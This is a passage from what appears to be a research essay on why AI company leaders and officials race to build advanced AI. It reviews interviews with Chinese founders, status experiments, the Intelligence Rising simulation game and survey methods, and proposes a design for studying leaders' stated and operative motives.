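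Others were answering questions about business. In Geopolitechs' *An exclusive interview with Zhipu CEO*, the interviewer, who runs an investment website, asked Zhang Peng about technical bottlenecks and how his company would make money. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* translates remarks from a panel in Beijing that January. Lin Junyang of Alibaba said that American laboratories put much of their computing into research on the next generation of models, while at Alibaba "just fulfilling delivery requirements already consumes the vast majority of our compute". Yao Shunyu of Tencent said that Chinese businesses were less willing to pay for AI, so many teams looked abroad for customers. Both remarks show how commercial pressure limits what the companies can do, but they don't explain the companies' motives.

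The AI scientist Song-Chun Zhu spoke most directly about a contest between countries. In January 2025 he told an outlet run by a state news agency that the race was above all a struggle to control the narrative. Yuan (2025) reports in *Song-Chun Zhu* that Zhu wanted China to explore alternatives to the American reliance on ever more data and computing. He directs an institute that works on such alternatives, so he would gain if officials agreed.

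None of these people said that they build AI because they fear American attack or coercion. Liang came closest when he discussed chips. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* reports that he told the investors DeepSeek bought from Huawei mainly to support a Chinese hardware industry, and that he used phrases such as "historic mission". Wanting independence from American suppliers is a defensive aim, but it explains DeepSeek's choice of chips better than its pursuit of AGI. The dangers of AGI never came up in the four hours, so he did not make the American leaders' argument that a careful company must reach AGI before a careless one.

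### Whether China sees a race to superintelligence

Several Western researchers think the race to superintelligence is mainly an American story. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write that China is not obviously talking or behaving, "at any rate in public", as if it wants to reach superintelligence first. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's judgement that American-linked actors constructed and promoted almost all of the story.

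Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee in April that Chinese policymakers wanted AI to raise productivity in areas such as manufacturing, health care and science, and were not aiming for AGI. He added that China's AI industry as a whole was running other races, in efficiency, adoption and robotics.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) collects expert statements about superintelligence, which support the same conclusion. The experts cited for the view that the first country to build it could dominate the rest mostly work in the United States. But nearly all the sources are in English, so the paper might leave out Chinese strategists who agree.

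The evidence on the other side comes from companies. Amadori and colleagues cite a report that Alibaba's chief executive had made AGI the company's primary objective, and Chan acknowledges that Alibaba and DeepSeek both talk about achieving it. Liang also told investors that a "singularity" was coming, after which a model could develop its own successors. Some Americans expect a decisive winner for this reason, but Liang expected OpenAI and Google to keep taking turns in the lead while China became the largest and cheapest producer.

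The focus on efficiency is also weaker evidence of different goals than it seems. Chan himself says that Chinese companies pursue efficiency largely because they lack chips and capital. Liang told investors that only a shortage of computing had stopped DeepSeek from training larger models, so with enough chips he would apparently do what the American companies do. A country that is behind on computing also has a reason to say that the race isn't about computing.

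Neither side of this dispute has much evidence from direct questioning. Chan cites national plans and industry data to support his claim about policymakers, and Rendall and colleagues rely mostly on other commentators. Interviewers have asked founders about AGI, but seldom whether they would mind if an American company built it first. So it could be true both that officials want economic growth and that some founders want AGI. The state does have some connection to the founders' ambitions, because a national AI investment fund invested in DeepSeek's first funding round. The fund may have wanted AGI, or only cheap models for Chinese industry.

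### How political risk changes answers

After the leak, Chinese media picked up Liang's remarks about depending on Nvidia and about China's persistent lag behind the United States. Within days DeepSeek suspended its next funding round, partly because the reports frustrated him, according to Fan and Li's sources. ChinaTalk notes that he had also said DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". That remark might interest American investigators and embarrass the Chinese government, which promotes domestic chips. But *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's surprising philosophy revealed in leak* (Feng, 2026) reports that his talk of restraint appealed to many Chinese readers.

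A Chinese founder can safely say that he is curious or that he wants China to contribute to science. Talking about military rivalry with the United States could bring American sanctions, and in China it would mean commenting on matters that officials prefer to handle themselves. A founder with a strong security motive would probably not mention it, so its absence from these interviews is weak evidence that founders lack it.

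Researchers have measured such caution among ordinary Chinese citizens with list experiments, in which people report only how many statements on a list apply to them. Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg, in *Self-Censorship of Regime Support in Authoritarian States* (2019), tested four common measures of support for the political system on an online sample. Support was 24.5 to 26.5 percentage points higher when they asked directly than when they used lists. In *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (2024), Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick found a similar or larger gap in two experiments. More than 90% of respondents expressed support for the Communist Party when asked directly, but the list experiments put support at an estimated 50% to 70%.

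With gaps this large, a direct answer is weak evidence of what someone believes. Suppose that 90% of people say they support the Party and 60% really do. If all the real supporters say so, then in every hundred people, 30 of the other 40 also claim to support it. Hearing someone express support therefore raises the probability that they mean it only from 60% to 67%. The true gap could be smaller, since careless respondents may overlook items on a longer list, or larger, since some people may not trust the list either.

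These results may not apply to founders. The experiments were about support for the political system among members of the public with little influence over policy. Robinson and Tannenberg found more self-censorship among wealthy and urban people, which suggests that founders might hide more of their views. Founders are also easy to identify, and they depend on officials for permits and sometimes for capital. But people who have prospered under the system may support it more sincerely than the average citizen does.

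### Access and translation

Foreign researchers seldom get to interview the founders. DeepSeek did not respond to an interview request from Reuters in January 2025, and Bloomberg's reporters had to rely on people who knew Liang's work. The Wall Street Journal reported soon afterwards that Chinese authorities were telling AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States. Those who do speak to foreigners are probably people whose employers trust them to stay on safe subjects. When an interview needs a company's approval, the company can choose the speaker and rule out questions, and a company with a state shareholder has to satisfy that shareholder too.

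English-speaking readers depend on translators, whose versions differ. In 2024 Waves told Liang that people were calling DeepSeek the industry's "catfish", a Chinese business term for a newcomer that stirs up sluggish competitors. ChinaTalk kept "catfish" and guessed that the term came from a television drama, while MR Online translated it as "disruptor". The outlet's name also varies in English between Waves, DarkWaves and An Yong, so a careless reader could count its two interviews as more than two.

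Translation affects the dispute about superintelligence, because the same Chinese speaker can seem to be pursuing AGI or only economic growth, depending on the translator. The headline of Zhu's interview uses 通用人工智能, the usual translation of AGI, but the English version calls it "general purpose artificial intelligence", which could describe a useful tool for many industries.

### What a sample from one country would get wrong

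A verified limit on AI that locked in the American lead would frustrate a Chinese founder who wants China to stop following, even if he had never feared the United States. It would also frustrate one who simply wants to find out whether AGI is possible. A researcher who interviewed only Americans would hear about Chinese ambitions from people with no direct knowledge of them. The researcher might miss these motives and conclude that both sides are racing for the same prize out of fear, and that a verified limit would satisfy both.

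Someone who interviewed only Chinese founders might wrongly conclude that hardly anyone is racing. The founders' silence about security doesn't prove a lack of fear, and their interviews leave out the American fears behind the chip restrictions that Liang called his main problem in 2024. Chan thinks those restrictions pushed Beijing to make self-sufficiency in chips a priority. If so, American fear of China has helped create a security motive among Chinese officials, whom almost nobody has interviewed about AI.

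## Experiments and simulation games with officials and leaders

Most of the evidence so far depends on what leaders said or wrote about their reasons. In an experiment, researchers can apply the counterfactual test more directly by strengthening one motive in a randomly chosen group and comparing that group's decisions with everyone else's. If the decisions differ by more than chance would explain, the motive affected them, whether or not anyone would admit it.

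### Making leaders worry about status

In *Losing Face and Sinking Costs* (2015), the political scientist Jonathan Renshon describes an experiment on the status motive. In autumn 2010, he studied 77 people on a course for senior executives at the Harvard Kennedy School. Most were American civil servants or military officers a step or two below the top ranks, and the services were often considering the officers for promotion to general or admiral. Renshon compared the group with 64 Boston-area adults of similar age, sex and education.

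Renshon randomly assigned each participant to write one of three essays. Some imagined something happening at work that could lower their standing with colleagues, and described how the worry would feel. Others imagined gaining status, and the rest described an ordinary working day. Those who wrote about losing status then reported feeling lower in status, respect and influence than those who wrote about an ordinary day, by about half a standard deviation if the groups were of equal size. They also said they valued status more. Renshon gives a p-value below 0.001 for this second result, but the test statistic beside it implies about 0.014, so one figure is probably a misprint.

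Participants then played the "Island Game", in which they controlled half of an island and 100 soldiers worth ten cents each. On every turn they could stop and keep the value of their remaining soldiers, or commit up to 15 of them to an attack. Capturing the whole island would have earned $200, but the chance was tiny and nobody succeeded. Renshon programmed the computer opponent so that the player was worse off after every turn, which meant that the longer people played, the more money they put into a losing fight.

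On average, participants who had written about losing status committed more soldiers than the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. A pattern appeared only when Renshon took into account participants' power, which he measured by whether they were on the Harvard course, how many subordinates they had managed in their careers, and how powerful they felt in daily life. Power had no detectable effect among those who wrote the neutral essay. Among those who wrote about losing status, less powerful people committed more soldiers than average and more powerful people committed fewer. Renshon plots these differences but does not give them in dollars, and he calls the evidence for effects in both directions tentative.

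Renshon's results show at most that fear of losing status made decisions worse among the less powerful participants. His abstract is bolder, claiming "strong evidence" of this effect without that limit. He also could not assign power at random, so something else about the powerful participants may have protected them, although he adjusted for age, education, anxiety and military service. The sample was small, with only about 26 people from the course writing each essay.

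Still, this is the only experiment discussed here that varied one of the four motives for racing among people close to power. It suggests that worry about rank can influence a decision on a different subject. If asked afterwards why they had kept playing, participants would probably have talked about the island and not the essay, much as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers talked about the stockings.

Status may affect heads of AI companies despite their power. Renshon argues that it can affect even powerful heads of state, because power is relative and leaders of strong countries have often believed they were in decline. If his result carried over to AI, fear of losing rank would have the most influence on leaders who felt they were falling behind.

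Renshon's experiment is hard to apply to AI leaders for two reasons. First, its essays were about a person's standing among colleagues, whereas an AI leader may worry about the rank of a company or a country. Renshon argues that leaders feel a threat to their group as a threat to themselves, but concedes that if they feel it less strongly, his experiment overstates the effect. Second, continuing to play the game was always a mistake, so the experiment measured persistence in a mistake. Nobody knows whether spending more on AI is a mistake of that kind, and a leader could race for status and still make money.

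### What small stakes can show

The participants could lose only ten dollars, whereas a chief executive may be deciding how to spend ten billion. Renshon replies that research on incentives has usually found a larger difference between paying people nothing and paying them a little than between paying them a little and paying them more. He adds that his participants were "fiercely competitive" and kept asking one another who had won.

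That shows they were paying attention, but it also complicates Renshon's design, because he describes the game as having nothing to do with status, and people who compare results afterwards have some status at stake. Those on the Harvard course knew one another and would meet again, so they may have had different reasons from the Boston group to avoid an embarrassing loss.

Psychologists also disagree about whether small real stakes are better than large imaginary ones. Renshon's later chapter, also called *Losing Face and Sinking Costs*, uses both, pairing the Island Game with a hypothetical investment decision. Neither closely resembles how a company or a government decides. Executives have boards and advisers, and usually have time to reconsider a decision. Renshon lists group dynamics, time pressure and organisational incentives among the factors he did not test, and any of them could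 strengthen or weaken the effect of a private worry. A small-stakes experiment is therefore better evidence that a motive can influence decisions than of how much it does so in practice.

### Experiments on AI and crises

Experiments on AI with national-security experts have so far varied the situation participants face, but not their motives. Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Algorithms and Influence Artificial Intelligence and Crisis Decision-Making*, asked whether and how AI affects military decisions. A Cato Institute summary of Lin-Greenberg's work describes survey experiments with American national-security practitioners, the same kind of people who answered the 2026 survey. Their decisions in an imagined crisis between states changed significantly when their own side or its rival used AI. This shows that AI can affect how a crisis unfolds, but the participants were responding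 to AI that already existed in the scenario and did not have to decide whether to build it.

A newer experiment is less directly about racing. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) studied 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. The cadets tried to identify a military target, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The study compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education, who had done the same task in an earlier study across nine countries. The cadets were less likely to trust the algorithm too much or too little.

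Kahn and colleagues think military training may explain this, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets were all at an American academy and took part later, when people had more experience of AI, so nationality or timing could also have contributed. The experiment varied the source of the advice, so a cadet's sensible trust in an algorithm does not show why they might want to race.

Policy researchers have used scenarios more loosely. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) imagined a Chinese blockade of Taiwan to explore how AI might affect decisions by top American officials. According to CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, what states know about AI capabilities will influence how they manage escalation. Beliefs about a rival's AI are relevant to the security motive, but handling a crisis is a different decision from approving a larger training run. No published experiment appears to have strengthened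 or weakened officials' reasons for competing over AI and then measured whether they still wanted to compete.

### Games that simulate the race

Some simulation games do let players decide whether to race. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, describe 43 sessions of the tabletop game Intelligence Rising, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Three of the researchers helped design the game and ran the sessions.

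Players form four teams, two representing the American and Chinese governments and two representing technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. Each turn covers two years. During a turn, each team divides up its AI research and chooses two policy actions, which can be almost anything from recruiting scientists to blockading Taiwan. Teams commit to their choices before seeing what the others have done, and can keep them secret. The facilitator then works out the results, often with dice.

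Teams do research to move up a chart of technologies towards "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A team that reaches it rolls dice to find out whether its system is safe, and earlier safety research affects the odds. Each team has its own conditions for winning, but in some outcomes everyone loses.

Few of the players seem to have been officials. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI. The other 38 were arranged by existing groups, including seven think tanks or charities, seven university courses and four AI companies. There is no category for government bodies, though three groups are listed as "other". In at least ten games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance.

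Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that companies almost always raced one another when research was public. Company teams told governments how important safety was, then neglected it until late in the game. In quite a few games, a side about to lose attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. Teams agreed to slow down or to develop the technology jointly in only a few games, and usually at least one party broke the agreement. Teams sometimes paused before reaching the most advanced AI, but no team that could deploy such a system ever delayed because of safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game.

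This last observation is the most striking, because many players were worried about AI themselves. The pressure to win may have overcome their caution. They may also have been acting as they thought a company would, or have wanted to see how the game would end.

The records behind these patterns are sparse. After each game the facilitator was supposed to fill in a form describing the main events and rating the presence of eleven themes, but forms exist for only 17 of the 43 games. About a quarter of the games also had a client report. In 2024 each of the three facilitators reread their own forms and listed what they had noticed, and a colleague who had not run any games helped them group the items. Most of the results are therefore phrases such as "often" or "in quite a few games", not counts. Even exact counts from the forms would not show how often a pattern occurred in the other 26 games.

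The facilitators had also designed the game and compared notes for years, so their recollections were not independent, as Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge.

### How a game can create the race it shows

Some of the patterns result from the game's rules. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that they designed the game so that, unless governments act early, "companies will race ahead and generate concerns". Governments struggled to keep up in most games, partly because of this design. The designers also made technology advance faster than they expected it to in reality, though they later thought the faster pace had proved more accurate.

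The victory conditions set by the designers matter more. Governments often accumulated military and cyber power because it counted towards winning, so players may have done this without wanting power or rank outside the game or fearing the other team. The designers describe the game as implicitly zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is another's loss. That is true of competing for status, but not necessarily of seeking security.

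Other rules made cooperation fragile. When teams signed a treaty, the facilitator could secretly ask each one whether it would comply or try to cheat, which might suggest cheating to a player who had not considered it. The game also ends after a limited number of turns, so a team that breaks a promise on the last turn will not have to deal with the others again, whereas governments normally will. But a real leader who believed that the first transformative AI would settle everything might also act as if there were a last turn.

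Role-playing adds a further difficulty, because somebody playing the American president has to guess what a president wants, and will probably draw on the common view that presidents want to beat China. Renshon mentions an experiment he ran with Joshua Kertzer in which students told to act as if they were leaders only acted more like themselves. So a player's choices may reflect a stereotype of leaders or the player's own character, and neither is evidence of what real leaders want.

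Gruetzemacher and colleagues saw that American players had trouble switching from playing a president of one party to playing one of the other. Teams usually portrayed the Chinese government as at least as careful about safety as the American one, but most of the games took place in the United States, Britain and elsewhere in Europe, and none in China. These portrayals therefore show how a mostly Western group imagines Chinese leaders, who have rarely been interviewed or surveyed themselves.

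The games are better evidence about incentives. Under these rules, intelligent and fairly cautious people mostly raced, and they did not need to be greedy or hostile to do so. But the core rules stayed nearly the same across the 43 games, so the results don't show which of them mattered. If teams had won by avoiding a catastrophe instead of by gaining power, the same players might have raced much less. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe the game as mainly a teaching exercise.

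### Whether the public can stand in for elites

Officials are scarce and busy, so researchers would like to run experiments on ordinary people and apply the results to elites. Kertzer tested whether this is reasonable in *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022). He collected 26 studies that ran the same experiment on both groups and compared how strongly each group responded. The responses differed significantly in 39 of 162 comparisons, or 24%. About eight would look significant by chance even if the two groups always responded alike. After Kertzer corrected for this, 19 remained significant, or 12%.

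He also compared the foreign-policy opinions of 5,741 elites and 20,479 members of the public between 1975 and 2018. The correlation between the two groups' opinions was as low as 0.38 in 2016. After he adjusted for demographic characteristics, it ranged from 0.76 to 0.90, depending on the year. Much of the apparent gap therefore seems to come from who joins the elite rather than from holding power.

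*Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer* (Guntermann and Lenz, 2022) rechecked the experimental result. Guntermann and Lenz removed comparisons that did not really test political decisions and combined similar ones, which raised the share of significant differences from 12% to 23%. They consider this broadly consistent with Kertzer's finding. A more serious problem, they found, was that only 28 of the experimental treatments had clearly affected the public and only 30 the elites. When a treatment affects neither group, the two will look the same even if they differ.

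Elites responded differently from the public in 43% of cases where a treatment had clearly affected the public, and in 63% of cases where it had clearly affected elites. These percentages probably exaggerate the gap between the two groups. Elite samples are often small, and a small sample tends to produce a significant result only when chance has made the effect look large, so selecting those cases makes elites seem more unusual than they are. But the 12% figure probably understates the gap, because small samples also miss many real differences. Guntermann and Lenz cite an estimate that the average political science study has only an 11% chance of detecting the effect it tests for.

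Later evidence is also mixed. In five experiments by Curtis Bram, local politicians, state legislators and members of the public were about equally willing to entrench their own party in power. Willingness was greatest among committed ideologues, politicians in competitive districts and people who found their opponents especially threatening. The West Point cadets, by contrast, differed from the public in how they used an algorithm's advice.

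Renshon suggests that researchers need to study real elites when elites differ from the public in something that matters to the theory. Power mattered in his experiment, and he notes that he would have overestimated the effect of status if he had studied only ordinary participants. For AI racing, the relevant differences probably include power, knowledge of rivals, responsibility for an organisation, and the prospect of personal fame or wealth. Members of the public could say how much risk is worth taking to stay ahead of China, but they have not had secret briefings on China's progress and will not be blamed if the United States falls behind.

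Elites can also differ from the public in what they believe about other people. *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (Kertzer, Busby and colleagues, 2026) compared surveys of 4,852 foreign-policy elites and 13,687 Americans between 2004 and 2024, and found that the elites consistently thought the public was more isolationist than it was. An official might similarly support an AI race because they misjudge what voters or foreign governments want. An experiment on the public would miss that mistake, because ordinary people do not have to guess what the public thinks before they act.

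## How to design a study that separates stated from operative motives

A study of motives has to reach the people who decide how fast to build AI, because members of the public cannot fully stand in for them. There may be only a few hundred of these decision-makers, and many will refuse to take part. No published study appears to combine a fixed list of decision-makers, questions about particular decisions, and choices that distinguish between motives, but researchers have tried most of these methods separately.

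### A list of the people who decide

The researchers would first choose a set of decisions, such as approving a very large training run, releasing a model ahead of a rival or restricting chip exports. For each decision, they would list everyone who could have approved it, blocked it or demanded changes. At a company, the list would include the chief executive, the board, the chief scientist and whoever controls the computing budget. In government, it would include department heads and the senior staff who drafted the options. The researchers would finalize the list before contacting anyone.

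*Conducting and Coding Elite Interviews* (Aberbach and Rockman, 2002) describes a similar way of sampling American officials. The researchers listed the top administrators in each federal agency, separated political appointees from career civil servants, and drew names at random from each group. *Exploring Elite Political Attitudes* (Aberbach, Chesney and Rockman, 1975) reports interviews with 126 of the 144 administrators contacted in 1970, or 87.5%, and with 77 members of Congress, a response rate of 70%. When Aberbach and Rockman tried Congress again in 1986–87, so few members agreed to be interviewed that the researchers used those interviews only as illustrations. AI leaders are at least as busy and sought after, so researchers should expect many refusals.

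Suppose researchers approach all 200 people on their list, and 110 agree to take part while 90 refuse. The researchers can compare the two groups on public facts, such as employer, seniority, control over budgets and past calls for a slowdown. They might find that 50 of the 200 approve budgets, but that only 10 of those 50 agreed to take part. The results would then mostly describe advisers, and a single percentage for "AI leaders" would be misleading. Giving the 10 budget-holders extra weight would help only if they resembled the 40 who refused, and the researchers wouldn't know whether they did.

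Aberbach and Rockman politely insisted that nobody else could substitute for the person they had sampled. In an AI study, an interview with a chief executive's aide might be useful, but the executive would still count as a refusal. The sample should also include Chinese officials and founders, even if nearly all of them decline, because readers could then see how much of the race the study missed.

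If interviewees mention other people who were involved, those people belong on a second list with its own response rate, so that their acceptances do not hide refusals on the first. In *Descriptive Accuracy in Interview-Based Case Studies*, Widner also recommends seeking out likely critics, people who previously held the same job, and people on both the winning and losing sides of an internal argument. Someone who argued for a smaller training run may remember which reasons prevailed.

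### Predictions written in advance

Before the first interview, the researchers would write down what they would expect from someone with each motive if one condition changed. They would then store these predictions where they could not alter them. Otherwise, they could make almost any answer fit almost any motive.

| Motive | Condition that changes | Prediction if the motive is operative | Result that counts against it |
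|---|---|---|---|
| Security | The feared rival can no longer do harm | The leader slows down | The pace stays the same |
| Material | A larger model would bring in no extra money | The leader cancels it | The leader builds it anyway |
| Status | Extra spending cannot change the company's rank | The leader cuts the spending | The leader spends it anyway |
| Ideological | A rival with the same values takes the lead | The leader lets it win, or helps | The leader keeps competing |

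The document also needs to predict what a leader would do if two conditions changed together, since a leader may have two motives that are each sufficient on their own. It should say which records each motive would probably produce. A leader worried about security would probably have asked for information about the rival's abilities before deciding, and one who wanted revenue would have asked for sales forecasts.

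Widner warns that hypotheses can become a straitjacket, and cites research on mayors who had expanded services for young children. The obvious guess was that the mayors wanted to prepare children for school. When asked an open question about why the programme mattered to them, some said they hoped to reduce violence, while others wanted to reduce inequality or build trust. A study of AI leaders needs room for motives outside the four, such as the curiosity that Liang described.

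### Asking about one decision

The invitation should describe the study only in general terms. Aberbach and Rockman put off questions about their hypotheses until after the interview, so that people would not adjust their answers to fit. Each interview would then concentrate on one dated decision, with questions in roughly this order:

1. In March the company approved this training run. How did you first hear of the proposal?
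2. What other options did people consider, and who supported them?
3. What information did you ask for before you decided?
4. What would have had to be different for you to choose a smaller run, or to wait six months?
5. What mattered most to the colleagues who disagreed with you? What do you think your main rival wanted?
6. Why was this decision important to you?

The interviewer asks "why" last because someone who has already given a reason may shape the rest of the story to fit it. Aberbach and colleagues spaced some related questions apart because they worried that officials would notice inconsistencies between their answers. Widner notes that people who have just discussed interest groups may give them too much weight in the next answer. The interviewer should therefore not mention China or a rival company until the fifth question, and should record whether the leader raised the subject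 first.

Naming the date in a question helps people remember what they knew at the time. Widner compares two interviews from late 2015 about the American military's role in Liberia's Ebola epidemic. One person, asked how useful the military had been, called it irrelevant because the epidemic ended before its treatment centres were ready. The interviewer asked the other person to think back to August and September 2014, when the outbreak was growing fast. That person recalled that forecasts then predicted more than a million infections, and that the military had prepared for them. If the question names no date, an AI executive might similarly explain a decision using facts about a rival that came out later.

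Widner cites research finding that people cannot recall about 20% of critical details after a year and 60% after five years, so the first interview should take place within a year of the decision.

The fourth question is the counterfactual test, put directly to the leader. People can be wrong about what they would have done, but researchers can check a specific answer. If an executive says a two-month delay in chip deliveries would have led to a smaller training run, planning documents may show whether anyone had prepared for one.

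Asking people about others can reveal their own attitudes. According to *The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025), this method relies on people projecting their own views onto others, but evidence that it works is scarce and people often misjudge their peers. In this study, many of the colleagues participants were asked about would also be participants, so researchers could compare what two people said about each other with what each said about themselves.

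Aberbach and Rockman favoured open questions, which let people answer in their own words, partly because researchers knew little about how officials thought. They also found that elites disliked "the straightjacket of close-ended questions". One administrator, asked whether conflict or consensus better described American society, complained of "being caught on the horns of a choice". AI leaders would probably object to choosing from a list of four motives, and the list would show them what the researchers were looking for.

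Evans advises testing the questions on one or two people first. Retired executives would be suitable, since a failed trial with them would not use up anyone on the interview list.

### Turning answers into data

Open answers need coding, meaning that readers sort them into categories. Aberbach and colleagues had two people code each interview independently, then measured their agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect. For administrators, agreement averaged 0.47 on direct answers, 0.37 on features that coders had to infer from an answer, and 0.22 on overall judgements about the interviewee. For members of Congress, the figures were 0.63, 0.60 and 0.49. The congressional coders were better educated, worked almost full time and resolved their disagreements as they went.

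Coders in an AI study should therefore record narrow facts, such as whether a leader mentioned a rival before the interviewer did or named a condition that would have stopped the project, rather than judge whether the leader "seemed driven by status". Impressions of honesty are unreliable too. Coders rated 79% of the administrators' interviews as frank or very frank, but their agreement on frankness was only 0.31.

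### Confidentiality and repeat interviews

Aberbach and Rockman promised to keep their transcripts closed until the interviewees had died. A study of AI leaders would need at least as much protection, because it would ask about budgets and rivals, while Aberbach and Rockman asked mostly about general views. But this protection also makes the findings harder for outsiders to check.

Removing names would not hide the identity of a leading company's head, so the researchers could publish results only for groups large enough to conceal individuals. Readers then could not check whether a quotation supported a conclusion. An independent auditor could read the full transcripts and recode a random tenth of them, which would test the coding but not whether the answers were true.

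Promises of confidentiality can also backfire. Bursztyn and colleagues compare anonymity guarantees to cheap talk and warn that stressing them may make people more guarded by suggesting that a question is dangerous. One plain statement of the terms is probably better than repeated assurances. It should include the risk that a court might demand the transcripts, since even a private journal became public in Musk v. Altman.

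A ten-year delay would protect most people while they were still in their jobs, and historians could check the answers sooner than if they had to wait for the interviewees to die. But governments would have to make many decisions about AI before anyone could see the evidence. The researchers could also let interviewees approve their quotations, which Widner says can make people more willing to speak. Some would remove their most revealing remarks, so the study should report how many quotations interviewees withdrew.

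The researchers should interview each leader again, ideally after the leader has left the job. Widner recommends return visits when interviewees made decisions in a crisis, because they often remember more between sessions, though they may also embellish. Aberbach and Rockman repeated old questions even when they had thought of better ones, because new wording would have made the answers hard to compare. By their second round of interviews, a few officials had read about the first. An AI leader who had read about the first round would know which answers the researchers interpreted as signs of a status motive.

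### What a list experiment would cost

Some leaders may be unwilling to admit, even in confidence, that they want recognition. In a list experiment, half of the leaders surveyed would see four ordinary considerations, such as staff advice or the price of electricity, and say how many had affected a decision. The other half would do the same with a fifth item added, "wanting to be recognised as first". Nobody would say which items applied. If the first group averaged 2.1 items and the second 2.4, the difference would suggest that recognition mattered to 30% of the leaders.

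The margin of error makes this almost useless for a group of 110. If the counts in each half of 55 people had a standard deviation of one item, the standard error of the difference would be √(1/55 + 1/55), or 0.19. The 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or about 37 percentage points, so the true share could be anywhere from zero to 67%. Even if everyone on the list of 200 took part, the margin would be about 28 points. A margin of 10 points would require 2 × (1.96 / 0.10)², or about 770 people, in each half, or 1,540 in total.

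Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, calculate that a list experiment typically has about 14 times the variance of a direct question put to the same number of people. The variance is higher because only half the participants see the sensitive item and the ordinary items add noise. A direct question to all 110 leaders would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. The list experiment gives a better estimate only if leaders would misreport their answers to the direct question often enough for the resulting bias to outweigh the list's extra noise.

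*Errata On Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)* puts the break-even point at a bias of 5.6 percentage points for 1,000 people and 3.9 points for 2,000. The same formula gives about 17 points for 110 people.

Biases that large seem unusual. Blair and colleagues compared 264 list experiments with direct questions and found that the gap was typically below 10 points. On average, people overstated their support for authoritarian regimes by 14 points and understated vote buying by 8, but questions about prejudice showed little sign of bias. In 98 of the 264 cases, the sample was so small that a direct question would probably have given a more accurate estimate.

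AI leaders could still be an exception. Blair and colleagues expect bias when people have someone in mind who could learn their answer, would prefer a different one, and could punish them for it. An executive asked about status might well have investors or regulators in mind, but nobody has measured this bias among AI leaders.

List experiments can also introduce errors. Bursztyn and colleagues found only two studies that compared their results with records for each respondent, and in both the lists were less accurate than direct questions. In one, on tax evasion by Ugandan firms, about 18% of reports of evasion were false with the list, compared with 5% with a direct question. The method also can't reveal motives that people hide from themselves, and a leader who wants to influence the published result can give a lower number.

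Giving everyone two lists, with the sensitive item on only one of them, would halve the variance and cut the margin from 37 points to 26. A better method for leaders is to have them answer a direct question on paper and seal the answer in an envelope. Blair and colleagues note that secret ballots can hide answers from an interviewer without adding noise. Crépon, Elsayed and Gazeaud (2025), in *Unbiased and Accurate*, tested a related method, the ballot-bag survey, on irregular migration in Egypt. Its estimates were close to those of a list experiment but varied much less.

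A list experiment would suit company staff better, since a sample of 1,540 is feasible there. The sensitive item could be "my company would keep racing even if its rivals stopped". However, this would measure what staff believe about their company, not what its leaders want.

### Choosing between agreements

A conjoint experiment would ask leaders to choose between possible agreements with their rivals. The agreements would differ in the capability of the leader's own systems, those systems' rank among all developers', the capability of the most feared rival, the leader's revenue, and public credit for the deal. Capability would be a score from independent testers, with today's best system set at 100.

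Rank and the rival's capability are hard to separate, because a leader whose only rival becomes weaker also moves up in rank. Adding a third company solves this. Before the task, each leader would name the rival they fear most and a developer they do not fear. The leader would then choose between A and B, and later between C and D:

| Feature | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Your capability | 110 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
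| Feared rival's capability | 105 | 60 | 60 | 115 |
| Your rank | First | Second, behind the developer you do not fear | First | Second, behind the feared rival |
| Your yearly revenue | $20 billion | $20 billion | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| Public credit | Shared | Shared | Shared | Shared |

A leader who wants status should choose A over B, and one who wants security should choose B, because the feared rival is much weaker in B. Both should choose C over D, so that pair cannot distinguish the motives. Unfortunately, people usually describe the race in terms closer to C and D, as a choice between leading and falling behind a dangerous rival.

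Choosing B does not prove a security motive, because an ideological leader might also want to hold back a rival with the wrong values. Another pair could make the feared rival physically unable to do harm without changing its values. A leader concerned only with security should then be willing to let that rival lead.

The other features help measure how much rank matters. If a leader prefers A, the researchers can raise the revenue in B to $25 billion and ask again. If the leader then switches to B, being first is worth less than $5 billion a year to them. The researchers could also offer a version of A in which nobody publishes the ranking. A leader who then switches to B apparently cared more about recognition than about being ahead.

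To test whether leaders want capability for its own sake, the researchers could keep the feared rival's score at 60 and offer a choice between first place with a score of 80 and second place with 110. A leader who only wants to know what AI can do should accept second place. Officials would see the same pairs with countries instead of companies, an ally instead of the harmless developer, and economic growth instead of revenue.

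Afterwards, the researchers would ask the leaders how much each feature had mattered and compare the answers with the leaders' choices, as Morris and colleagues did with homes and films. A leader might say that rank was unimportant after repeatedly accepting a stronger rival in order to be first. That would be a measurable gap between stated and operative motives, at least within the task.

### Mistakes and pretence

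People often choose carelessly in conjoint tasks. *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments* (Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues, 2026) repeated eight published studies and gave participants the same choice twice, a few moments apart. On average, they chose the same option 77% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. None of the 9,472 participants across the surveys reported noticing the repetition.

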